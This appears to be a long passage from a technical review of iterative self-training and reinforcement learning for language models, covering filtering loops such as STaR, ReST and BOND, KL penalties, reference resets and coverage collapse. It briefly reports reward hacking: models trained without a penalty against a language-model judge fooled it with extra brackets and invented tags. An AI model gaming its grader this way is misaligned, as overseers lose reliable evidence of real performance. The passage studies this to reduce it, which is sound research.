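Refreshing the samples added between 1.0 and 1.7 points in all four comparisons, and the training curves show the pattern the theory predicts. Fitting the same stored answers for longer eventually made the model worse. With the smallest model, the one-shot and refreshed versions were almost level after 5,000 steps, at 54.44 and 54.33. The one-shot version then fell to 51.78 by step 9,000, while the refreshed version peaked at step 8,000. On GSM8K, the one-shot Qwen3.5-9B run lost its whole gain between steps 16,000 and 24,000 and finished at 92.04.

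These results are weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Each entry is the score of the best checkpoint from a single run, and choosing the best checkpoint favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates. A second one-shot run of the smallest model, on a single GPU, peaked at 52.92, so the two one-shot runs differed by 1.5 points, more than the 1.0 that refreshing added. The 1.7-point gain on HumanEval is about three of its 164 problems.

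The refreshed runs also received new samples, and Shu and colleagues didn't match the total budgets. A fair test would give the one-shot method the same number of answers, all from the base policy. They acknowledge this and add that their logs contain no direct measurements of coverage or effective sample size. The refreshed runs may have done better because they found rare correct answers, or because fresh data slowed overfitting.

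The methods differ more in computing time than in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, one-shot training was slightly more accurate than GRPO and took 6.8 hours on GSM8K and 13.8 on MATH, compared with 45.4 and 55.7 for GRPO. Part of the saving comes from generating and scoring all the answers before training starts, so total computing time may have fallen by less. Refreshing the reference policy repeats that work in every round.

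## Loops that filter answers and fine-tune

Many published self-training loops sample answers from the latest model, discard some and fine-tune on the rest. Instead of exponential weights, they give every answer they keep a weight of 1 and every other answer a weight of 0. Each round's policy is the prior for the next, because the latest model supplies the samples. Further rounds move the policy only if the filter would still remove something from a set of answers that has already passed it.

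### Filters with a fixed standard

Suppose a checker marks each answer right or wrong and the trainer keeps the right ones. If the base policy is right with probability p, one exact round gives

π₁(y) = π₀(y)/p for right answers, and 0 for wrong ones

Every answer from π₁ is right, so an exact second round discards nothing and π₂ = π₁. The loop therefore reaches its fixed point, the base policy restricted to right answers, after one round.

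Exponential weights approach the same limit gradually. With a pass/fail reward, each exact round multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). In the multiplication example with β = 0.72, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, then 4:1, then 16:1. The filter reaches this limit in one exact round, so stopping after fewer rounds doesn't give a milder policy. It also has no β to adjust.

A fixed score threshold works the same way. If the trainer keeps answers that score above 0.8, every answer from the resulting policy scores above 0.8, so repeating the filter changes nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.9 in the next round does change the policy, but the result is the same as using 0.9 from the start, so only the highest threshold affects the final policy. Singh and colleagues also mention an earlier method that replaced the checker with a majority vote among the model's own answers. Repeating this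 filter also changes nothing, since after one exact round all the answers to a prompt agree.

### Filters that compare answers with each other

Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the chance that a random answer from the current policy scores no higher than y. The best of N answers scores no higher than y only if all N do, and this has probability F(y)^N. Selecting the best of N from the new policy raises this to the power N again. After M exact rounds, the probability is

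F(y)^(N^M)

which is the formula for a single selection among N^M base answers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this identity to replace one expensive selection with several cheap ones. With N = 2 and M = 5, the loop reaches the best of 32.

The table assumes that no two answers have the same reward and that each answer is rare. Percentiles refer to the base policy's answers, ranked by reward.

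| Rounds of best-of-2 | Same as best of | Percentile of the median answer | Share from the base policy's top 1% | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0 | 1.0% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 70.7 | 2.0% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 84.1 | 3.9% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 91.7 | 7.7% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 95.8 | 14.9% | 1.84 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.9 | 27.5% | 2.50 |

A single round of best-of-32 needs 32 samples for every answer it keeps. Five rounds of best-of-2 need ten samples, two per round, if the network fits each intermediate policy well.

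Best-of-N is a kind of exponential reweighting. Sessa and colleagues show that it matches the fixed-reference target when the reward is log F(y) and β is 1/(N − 1), so the reward exponent c is N − 1. Over five rounds of best-of-2, c is therefore 1, 3, 7, 15 and then 31. If the reward stayed at the base policy's log F, moving-prior iteration would add only 1 to c per round, and five rounds would give the best of six. Best-of-2 sharpens faster because each round ranks answers against the improved policy. Each round squares F, which doubles log F, so the five rounds add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to c.

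Selection also compounds when each round keeps the top fraction q of its samples. The second round keeps the top q of the first round's top q, so k exact rounds keep the top q^k of the base policy. Five rounds with q = 1/2 leave the top 1/32. This is stricter than best-of-32 sampling, which takes 36 percent of its answers from below that cutoff.

With a pass/fail reward, many answers tie. The next table gives the probability of a correct answer in the multiplication example, assuming the trainer breaks ties at random.

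| Rounds | Keep right answers | exp(r/β), β = 0.72 | Best of 2 | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.360 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.941 | 0.832 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Best-of-2 keeps a wrong answer when both samples are wrong, and keeping the top half includes wrong answers until at least half the samples are right. Both rules therefore need several rounds to reach the fixed point that the right-answer filter reaches in one. All four preserve the base odds between right answers.

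Those odds change if the trainer breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as preferring the shorter answer. In the four-answer example, B and C have the same reward, and B is 3.3 times as likely under the base policy. With random tie-breaking, picking the best of 32 samples selects B 56 percent of the time and C 17 percent. If C always wins a tie, C is selected 69 percent of the time and B 3 percent. The tie-breaking rule acts as a small extra reward, and its effect compounds with repeated selection, like that of any other difference in rank.

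An anchor limits this compounding only if it is strong enough. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) study a loop that mixes the base policy π₀ back in after each selection. They prove that the loop converges to a policy that maximizes the average of log F, with F measured against that policy's own answers, minus a KL penalty to π₀ with coefficient α. This policy has the form π ∝ π₀·F^(1/α).

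With a continuous range of rewards, the limit can be worked out by supposing that it equals the best of N base answers for some N. Write u for an answer's rank under the base policy, from 0 to 1. Then F is u^N, and π/π₀ is proportional to u^(N−1). Matching the powers gives N − 1 = N/α, or

N = α/(α − 1)

With α = 2 the loop settles at the best of two, and with α = 1.1 at the best of eleven. If α is 1 or less, the policy keeps sharpening until only the very best answers remain. A loop that keeps ranking answers against its own latest output therefore needs a much stronger anchor than one with a fixed numerical reward, where any positive α limits the exponent.

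### STaR, ReST, ReST-EM, RAFT and BOND

Five well-known methods are similar in outline but differ in which model samples the answers, how much weight each answer gets, and what pulls the policy back towards the base model.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on its own written reasoning. In each round, the latest model produces one solution per problem by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. The trainer keeps the solutions with the right final answer and fine-tunes the original model on them. For each problem the model fails, STaR also supplies the right answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and removes the hint before training. These solutions come from the hinted model, so training can include some that the unhinted model would almost never write, and the target is no longer the base policy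 restricted to right answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the hints raised the share of training problems with a usable solution from 69.7 to 86.7 percent, and accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent.

ReST uses a learned reward model instead of a checker. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied it to machine translation. A "Grow" step samples many translations from the latest policy, and several "Improve" steps then fine-tune on those above a rising threshold. Each Improve step starts from the previous one's weights. The training data also contain the original human translations, filtered by the same threshold. With unlimited data, a step with threshold τ has the target

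π_{k+1}(y) ∝ (1 − λ)·p(y) + λ·π_k(y) for rewards above τ, and 0 otherwise

where p is the distribution of human translations and λ is the share of model samples before filtering. Once all of the policy's answers pass τ, repeated steps pull it towards the human translations that also pass. The pull is weak, though. On a German–English dataset, Gulcehre and colleagues drew 100 samples for each human translation. If half of the human translations pass the threshold, each Grow step closes only about half a percent of the remaining gap.

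In Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, the latest policy samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem, and a checker keeps up to ten correct ones per problem. Each round starts fine-tuning from the base model again and adds no human solutions to the training data.

RAFT, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, selects answers by rank. Gulcehre and colleagues say it keeps a fixed top fraction of the current samples and fine-tunes once per sampling step. Singh and colleagues say it keeps the highest-reward answer to each prompt. Under either description, its selection compounds when rewards take many values.

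BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N selection would return. In the iterative version, the samples come from an anchor policy that starts as the base model and is periodically replaced with a copy of the latest policy. The anchor is therefore a moving reference and doesn't pull the model towards the base policy. J-BOND, a practical variant, uses best-of-2 and a running average of the policy's weights as its anchor. Its extra KL penalty also measures distance from this anchor.

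| Method | Who samples | Which answers survive | Pull towards the base model | Do exact rounds compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Latest model, greedy | Right final answer | Restart from base weights | No, apart from the hints |
| ReST | Latest policy | Score above a threshold | Human translations in the data | Only if the highest threshold rises |
| ReST-EM | Latest policy | Right answer, at most ten per problem | Restart from base weights | No |
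| RAFT | Latest policy | Top fraction, or best per prompt | None described | Yes |
| Iterative BOND | Copy or running average of the latest policy | Best of N | None | Yes |

The BOND experiments fit the compounding formula. On a summarization task, single-target runs with N = 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, sooner for smaller N, while iterative runs with N = 2 or 4 kept improving. Both versions reached about the same reward at a given KL divergence from the base model, as expected if repeated small selections lead to the same policies as one large selection.

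The formula also predicts how fast iterative BOND should move away from the base policy. After M rounds of best-of-2, the KL divergence is M log 2 − 1 + 2^(−M), so each round after the first few adds nearly 0.69. Sessa and colleagues observed a steady, roughly linear rise when they trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND. The formula matches only the shape of that rise, because J-BOND estimates ranks from two samples and moves its reference gradually. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the trainer doesn't have to commit to one level of regularization, but the trainer still has to choose when to stop, which determines how far the policy moves.

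### Restarting from the base weights

STaR and ReST-EM both generate data with the fine-tuned model, then discard its weights and train the original model on the new data. Zelikman and colleagues do this to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues do it to limit drift from the base model. With a fixed reference, the base policy remains the prior. Restarting from the base model does not guarantee this, because the new data come from the fine-tuned model.

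By the rule of Shu and colleagues, a complete fit learns the sampler's distribution times the weight, wherever the network starts. In the four-answer example at β = 1, if the round-one policy supplies the round-two data without a correction, D's target is 0.136 from either set of starting weights, rather than the fixed-reference value of 0.043.

Restarting does act as an anchor when the fit is incomplete. If each round covers only a fraction φ of the distance to its target, a loop that continues from the latest weights adds φ/β to the reward exponent, as in any loop whose rounds stop early. A loop that restarts produces

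π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−φ) · [π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β)]^φ

so its exponent follows c_{k+1} = φ(c_k + 1/β) and levels off at φ/[(1 − φ)β]. With φ = 0.8 and β = 1, the limit is 4. After three rounds the restarted loop has an exponent of 1.95 and the continued loop 2.4, and after ten they have 3.6 and 8. D overtakes B in the ninth round of the restarted loop and in the fifth of the continued one. The anchor weakens as the fit improves. At φ = 0.95 the limit is 19, and a complete fit removes it altogether.

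The starting weights matter more on prompts outside the training set, where no sampled answers determine what the network should learn. Singh and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and compared restarting with continuing. The two versions did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted version did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test that wasn't part of the training. Restarting therefore seems to protect abilities that the training data don't cover, even though it doesn't hold the policy near the base on the training problems.

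### Changes after the first round

If exact filtering for correct answers changes nothing after the first round, any later change must come from the sampling, the fitting or each prompt's weight. ReST-EM provides early examples of such changes, using PaLM 2 models in 2023. On MATH, the larger model's accuracy was 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round for both MATH and APPS.

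That steady rise is a sign of inexact rounds. After one exact round, the model would correctly answer every training problem that the base model had any chance of solving. Singh and colleagues suspect that the decline on APPS was due to overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the later rounds on MATH helped only by supplying more data. They sampled three times as many solutions from the base model and trained once, which gave 40.3 percent accuracy, compared with 41.9 percent after three ordinary rounds. With unlimited samples and complete fits, both procedures would have the same target. The 1.6-point difference comes from one run of each, and results varied enough elsewhere in their experiments that accuracy was slightly lower with 4,000 training questions than with 2,000. If the advantage of repeated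 rounds is real, several mechanisms could produce it.

Training on some problems helps the model solve others that were missing from the first dataset. In STaR's arithmetic experiments without hints, for example, the model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter. On GSM8K, the loop without hints took 36 rounds to reach its final accuracy of 10.1 percent. Zelikman and colleagues observe that improvement ends once the model stops solving new training problems.

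The balance between problems changes as well. In 32 samples, a model solves an easy problem with an 80 percent solve rate about 26 times on average, and a hard one with a 5 percent rate about 1.6 times. ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem reduces this imbalance from 16:1 to about 6:1. If the hard problem's solve rate then rises to 25 percent, the next dataset contains about eight solutions to it and still ten to the easy one. The filter's target for each problem stays the same, but a larger share of the training is now on the hard problem.

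If a round of training doesn't fully fit its data, later rounds can still improve the policy, even when the data cover every problem. STaR's default schedule starts with 40 training steps and adds 20 percent in each round, so the tenth round gets about five times as much training as the first. In ReST's German–English experiment, a second Grow step raised the average reward from 77.8 to 83.1. The last filtering threshold in the first Grow step was at least 95 on the same scale, so a policy that matched its filtered data would have scored above 95. The two averages come from sentences outside the training set, but their distance from 95 suggests that the policy was far from fully fitting its data in the first round. Human raters nevertheless preferred the translations after one Grow step to those after two.

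Decoding settings can still make the effect of a right-answer filter compound over rounds. ReST-EM samples at a decoding temperature of 0.7, which favours answers that are already common. If the model chose a whole answer in one step, each round would raise the odds between two right answers to the power 1/0.7. Odds of 3.3 to 1 would become 5.6 after one round, 12 after two and 33 after three, although both answers pass the checker every time. Real models apply the temperature token by token, so these numbers only illustrate the direction. Small samples can narrow the range of answers further by missing some at random.

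Singh and colleagues checked diversity through pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is right. The final PaLM 2-L model beat the base model at every K they tested, usually by the most at K = 1, so any narrowing was too small to cancel the gain in accuracy. They compared only the final model with the base model, so a gain in the first round could have hidden a loss in later ones. A majority vote over 64 answers raised the trained model's score on MATH to 48.8 percent and the base model's to 44.0. The base model with voting therefore did better than the trained model's single answers, which scored 41.9.

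Filtering may also affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and describes it as often improving accuracy but worsening calibration. The fixed point suggests one possible reason. If the base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 80 percent, an exact filter makes it answer both correctly every time. Agreement among its answers then no longer shows which problem was harder for the base model.

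## Reinforcement learning and preference training with a fixed or reset reference

A filtering loop usually fits the network to a whole dataset before it samples again. Reinforcement learning samples a small batch, takes a few gradient steps and samples again, often thousands of times, so a round is harder to define. The definition depends on which policy the KL penalty measures distance from and how often the trainer replaces that policy.

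### Two policies called the reference

At NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version of GRPO. Their objective is the average, over sampled answers, of

min[ρA, clip(ρ)·A] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where ρ = π(y)/π_old(y)

The advantage A is the answer's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation. The policy π_old is the copy of the model that generated the batch, and π_ref is the reference policy in the penalty. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.4, which removes the incentive to move a probability any further on one batch.

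Both π_old and π_ref are earlier versions of the model, and people sometimes call either one the reference. Liu and colleagues replace π_old after every four gradient steps but keep π_ref the same for whole stages of training. Because π_old stays so close to the policy, clipping limits how much the policy changes per batch but not how much it changes overall. If ten batches in a row each raise a probability by a factor of 1.4, it rises 29-fold.

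Huang and colleagues separate the two roles in their theory. One version of their algorithm samples new answers before every gradient step, so it needs neither the ratio nor the clipping. Their guarantee still holds for this version because the proof relies on the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

If π_ref is always the base policy, the optimum is the fixed-reference target, however π_old changes. Without a penalty, the objective does not include the base policy, and the steps accumulate, limited only by the maximum reward. With reference resets, training between two resets is one round of moving-prior iteration and, if it converges, adds 1/β to the reward exponent c.

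Dividing by the standard deviation makes published values of β hard to compare. With a pass/fail reward and a pass rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 2 when p is 0.5 and by about 10 when p is 0.99, so the same β is five times weaker relative to the reward in the second case.

### How published recipes treat the reference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model. The best-known version, described by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, penalizes distance from the model as it was at the start of this last stage. That starting model is the base policy here, although it has already learned from human-written examples. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient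 Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the OpenAI method also trains on some of the original pretraining text as a second anchor. In their own RLHF experiments on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model, they searched for the best fixed β between 0.03 and 0.08.

Several recent recipes for mathematics and code have no KL penalty, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the recipes for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 models. Their developers have argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and that a penalty slows it down. Ackermann and colleagues compared both options on GSM8K with two kinds of reward: a fixed rule that checks the final answer, and a score from a small language model that could see the correct solution. The table gives the true accuracy in percent.

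| Reward | Model size | No penalty | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the rule, the penalty lowered accuracy and had no benefit. With the judge, the larger unpenalized model ended up almost always wrong, and unpenalized models produced extra brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge. The researchers didn't tune the penalty (0.05) for these tasks, so a smaller one might have lowered accuracy less in the first two rows. Still, the results suggest that dropping the penalty is much safer with a strict checker than with a judge that a model can mislead.

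Kimi k1.5 and its successor K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, build the reference into the loss itself. As Huang and colleagues describe the method, each iteration minimizes the average of

[β log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (r(y) − r̄)]²

where π_t is the model at the start of the iteration and r̄ is its average reward. The samples come from π_t, which also appears in the denominator, so each iteration's result becomes the next one's prior. The loss pushes each answer's log-probability up or down by its reward divided by β, compared with the average. It can't reach zero exactly, because r̄ differs slightly from the constant that would make the probabilities sum to one. Huang and colleagues show that the mismatch adds a pull towards π_t.

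The four-answer example shows how large this pull is. At β = 1, an exact round multiplies the odds of B against A and of D against B by 2.7. Minimizing the Kimi loss multiplies them by 2.5 and 2.2, and D ends at 0.034 instead of 0.043. Each iteration therefore adds a little less than 1/β to the exponent, and answers with equal rewards keep their odds. Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that kept a KL penalty. But the penalty is relative to the latest policy, so it can't keep the model near the base policy over many iterations.

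Huang and colleagues place the DeepSeek training procedures, including the one for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, among those that combine clipping, a KL penalty and periodic reference resets. ProRL, an NVIDIA project with many of the same researchers as *Scaling Up RL*, also combines all three. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.0001 and replace the reference when validation scores fall sharply or stop improving, rather than at fixed intervals.

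Direct preference optimization (DPO) works without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one, and it treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the answer's reward. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

The DPO loss is lowest when the implied rewards match how often raters prefer one answer to another. In the four-answer example, B's reward is one higher than A's, so raters would choose B over A 73 percent of the time. With β = 1, DPO makes the odds of B against A 2.7 times what they are under π_ref.

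In a weighted fit, the policy that supplies the samples acts as the prior. In DPO, the prior is the policy in the denominator, regardless of which model wrote the pairs, as long as the pairs cover the relevant answers. Online DPO collects new pairs from the current model but keeps the base policy in the denominator, so it still has the fixed-reference target. Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed, copies the current policy into the denominator after a set number of updates. If it then trains on the same pairs, the same 73 percent preference multiplies the odds by 2.7 a second time, although the raters have supplied no new information. Iterative versions of DPO that collect new pairs and replace the denominator multiply the odds repeatedly in the same way.

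| Recipe | Policy from which it measures distance | When that policy changes | Result if every stage converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a fixed penalty | Base policy | Never | Fixed-reference target |
| DAPO, GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | None | – | Highest-reward answers only |
| Kimi k1.5 and K2 | Latest policy | Every iteration | Moving-prior iteration, slightly damped |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Earlier copy of the policy | Periodically | Moving-prior iteration |
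| ProRL, *Scaling Up RL* | Earlier copy of the policy | When progress stalls | Moving-prior iteration |
| Online DPO | Base policy | Never | Fixed-reference target |
| TR-DPO | Earlier copy of the policy | After a set number of updates | Moving-prior iteration |

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method by Noukhovitch and colleagues, periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its weights, then restarts the average from the initial policy. Despite its similar name, it moves the policy back, whereas a reference reset moves the reference forward to the policy.

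### Resets in a long training run

Liu and colleagues introduced resets because, as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the policy almost stopped changing. They trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, for roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. Near the end of the first stage, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training recovered and, with the same settings, validation scores kept rising. Over eight stages, average accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming.

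This is good evidence that a stalled run can continue, but weaker evidence that the new reference was responsible. Each "hard reset" also cleared the optimizer's stored statistics about past gradients, which alone can stop a run from diverging. Several later stages also made other changes, such as more samples per prompt, a penalty for answers that never end, and a longer context. Liu and colleagues didn't report a run that cleared the optimizer without changing the reference.

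The small KL penalty is another reason for caution. At β = 0.0001, one unit of reward offsets 10,000 nats of KL divergence, or more than 1.2 nats per token for an answer that fills the 8,096-token context. With a pass/fail reward and no rescaling, the fixed-reference target already multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^10,000. A reset can hardly sharpen that target, so if resets helped, it was probably by changing the path of training. Even a weak penalty can affect that path once most sampled answers earn the same reward, because the reward then has little effect on the updates.

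### Resets compared with a shrinking penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large existing reward model as the gold standard. They labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries with this gold model, trained a smaller reward model on the labels, and trained the policy against the smaller model. They then scored the results with the gold model. Its scores can differ from what people want, but this set-up makes the smaller model's errors easy to measure. They used each batch for only one update, so π_old had no separate effect, and they left out the division by the standard deviation.

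The table gives the percentage of test posts for which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
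| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resetting the reference every 200 steps improved GRPO by 8 to 16 points in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. In DPO, it changed the result by less than two points in either direction.

By the β/k identity, a trainer could get the same exact target by keeping the base policy as the reference and weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tried this with Pythia 1B in two ways. First, they compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. Five converged stages at 0.3 give an exponent of 5/0.3, or 16.7, which is the same as 1/0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar scores from the reward model they trained against, roughly as the identity predicts. But the gold score was clearly higher with resets. (By a strict count, 1,200 steps are six stages, which correspond to a fixed penalty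 of 0.05. That value lay inside the range they searched, and no fixed penalty matched the resets.)

In the second, closer comparison, the trainer keeps the base policy as the reference and sets the penalty to β/i in stage i. If every stage converges, this schedule and the reset run reach the same policy at the end of every stage. The schedule did notably better than a constant penalty but didn't match the resets. Ackermann and colleagues report this result as training curves for one small model, so the size of the gap between the schedule and the resets is uncertain.

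Resets also lost most of their advantage on a different task, the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. A GPT-4.1 Nano model supplied the preferences and judged the final answers. The table gives win rates in percent. The last column shows gradient regularization, the researchers' own method, which penalizes large gradients and has no KL penalty.

| Qwen2.5 size | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
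|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Across three repetitions of the whole procedure, including reward model training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 30.4 percent with a fixed reference, 30.6 percent with resets and 32.6 percent with gradient regularization. Resets beat the fixed reference only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

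### Why the same target gave different results

On the exact path of policies, π₀ times exp(c·r), the average reward rises steadily with c, so two policies on this path with the same average reward are the same policy and have the same gold score. If the reward-model scores in the first comparison were truly equal, at least one run had left the path. An explanation must account for how that happened and why it hurt the fixed-reference run more.

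Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a reset holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage, whereas a weaker penalty for moving away from the base policy does not. They connect this to how flat the reward is around the policy. Late in a stage, training tends to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. There, the reward model seldom gives very different scores to nearly identical answers. If the true reward changes smoothly, such large differences are mistakes, so the reward model should be more accurate in flat regions. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have, and it doesn't cover flat regions where the reward model is wrong.

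Their measurements partly support this account. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumped and then fell, and the reward model's errors on the policy's current answers fell with it. The gradient would jump and fall this way in any run that approaches an optimum, because a reset removes the penalty's opposing pull and the gradient is zero at the optimum. The fall in errors is more informative, as is the success of gradient regularization, which directly favors small gradients.

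Incomplete convergence could also explain the gap. Suppose the policy has just reached the optimum of stage i − 1. After a reset, the policy equals its reference, so the penalty does not yet offset any of the reward's push. With the shrinking schedule, the pull towards the base policy still cancels a fraction (i − 1)/i of that push, leaving 1/i. The reset run therefore starts the fifth stage with five times the net push, although both runs have the same distance to cover.

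In a simple model with constant gradients where each reset stage covers 90 percent of the distance to its target, the shrinking schedule covers 90 percent in its first stage but only 37 percent in its fifth. After five stages, the exponents are 4.5/β with resets and 3.8/β with the schedule. The Adam optimizer, which they used, rescales gradients and would recover some of the lost speed, but it can't remove the sampling noise, which stays about the same while the useful signal shrinks.

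Slow progress along the exact path would lower the reward-model score and change the gold score with it, so it can't by itself explain a difference in gold score at the same reward-model score. But unfinished stages also tend to leave the path, because early gradient steps favour answers that are already common. This fits another of their experiments, in which longer stages gave a better gold score for a given distance from the initial model when the total was 1,500 steps, although stages of 400 steps took too much compute for general use. The flatness account predicts the same result, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Running the shrinking schedule with every stage trained to convergence would be a better test.

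The two runs may not share an exact optimum in the first place. Training code often estimates the penalty for each sampled answer as

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

which is the formula Liu and colleagues give. Its average is KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended. But if the estimate is part of the loss and the samples are treated as fixed, its average gradient is −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). The optimum is then the one GX-Chen and colleagues derived for the reversed penalty, and the β/k identity no longer holds. In the four-answer example, two rounds with this penalty at β = 1 give B a probability of 0.19 and D 0.63, while one round at β = 0.5 gives 0.15 and 0.66. Ackermann and colleagues put their software library's standard estimate in the loss, so this probably applies to their runs. The effect in the example is small, and it might not account for much of the gap.

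### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why resets could improve the path. They measure coverage by C, the average over prompts of 1/π(best answers), which is the expected number of samples needed to see one best answer. A small C means good coverage. They prove that ordinary policy-gradient training can start with good coverage and lose almost all of it while the average reward increases at every step.

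An example with three answers shows how this begins. The last two columns give each probability's initial relative rate of change under an ordinary gradient step and under exact reweighting.

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Gradient step | Exact reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.27 |
| Second best | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.73 |

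The average reward rises in both cases. Under exact reweighting, the best answer's probability grows by the largest factor. The gradient step changes each answer's score in proportion to its current probability. Because the second-best answer is common, its score rises enough that the best answer loses probability. As the best answer becomes rarer, its updates become smaller and it takes longer to recover.

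For any accuracy ε up to 1/64, their theorem gives a problem with one prompt in which C starts at 6 or less, so the best answers start with a probability of at least one in six. Before the average reward settles within ε of the maximum, C reaches a value exponential in 1/√ε, and the number of steps grows at least as fast. The model has one adjustable score per answer and exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can cause this failure. Drawing several answers from the base policy and keeping the best would have solved the problem almost at once.

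A KL penalty to the base policy doesn't prevent the collapse, whatever its strength. For the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty must be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak counteracts the collapse only after coverage has become exponentially worse. The penalty's pull on an answer is also proportional to the answer's current probability, so it too weakens as the answer becomes less likely. This is consistent with the formula for the fixed-reference target, which still favours the best answers, because the theorem is about how long training takes to reach that target.

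With resets, a strong penalty can keep each stage short and easy, and the policy can still go far over many stages. Huang and colleagues prove that after T stages the average reward is within β log(2C)/T of the maximum, where C is the base policy's value. For most prompts, the best answers also keep at least half their base probability throughout. The condition is that each stage ends within a KL divergence of

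1 / (64·C·T²·log(eT))

from its exact target. With C = 6, T = 10, β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the reward guarantee is 0.25, and the coverage guarantee applies to at least 72 percent of prompts. But every stage has to finish within about 0.000008 nats of its target. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so real runs may do well without meeting it. Common practice, with one to four gradient steps per batch, is nevertheless far from the careful optimization that the theorem assumes.

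They also show that simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the Kimi method can meet the condition when the model adjusts only a linear layer over fixed features and the reward is linear in those features. For the simplified PPO, the number of steps then grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially in 1/√ε. This advantage is certain only for small ε. Without constants, the exponential exceeds 1/ε³ only when ε is below about 0.0035. The analysis also treats each answer as a single unit, whereas real models generate answers token by token.

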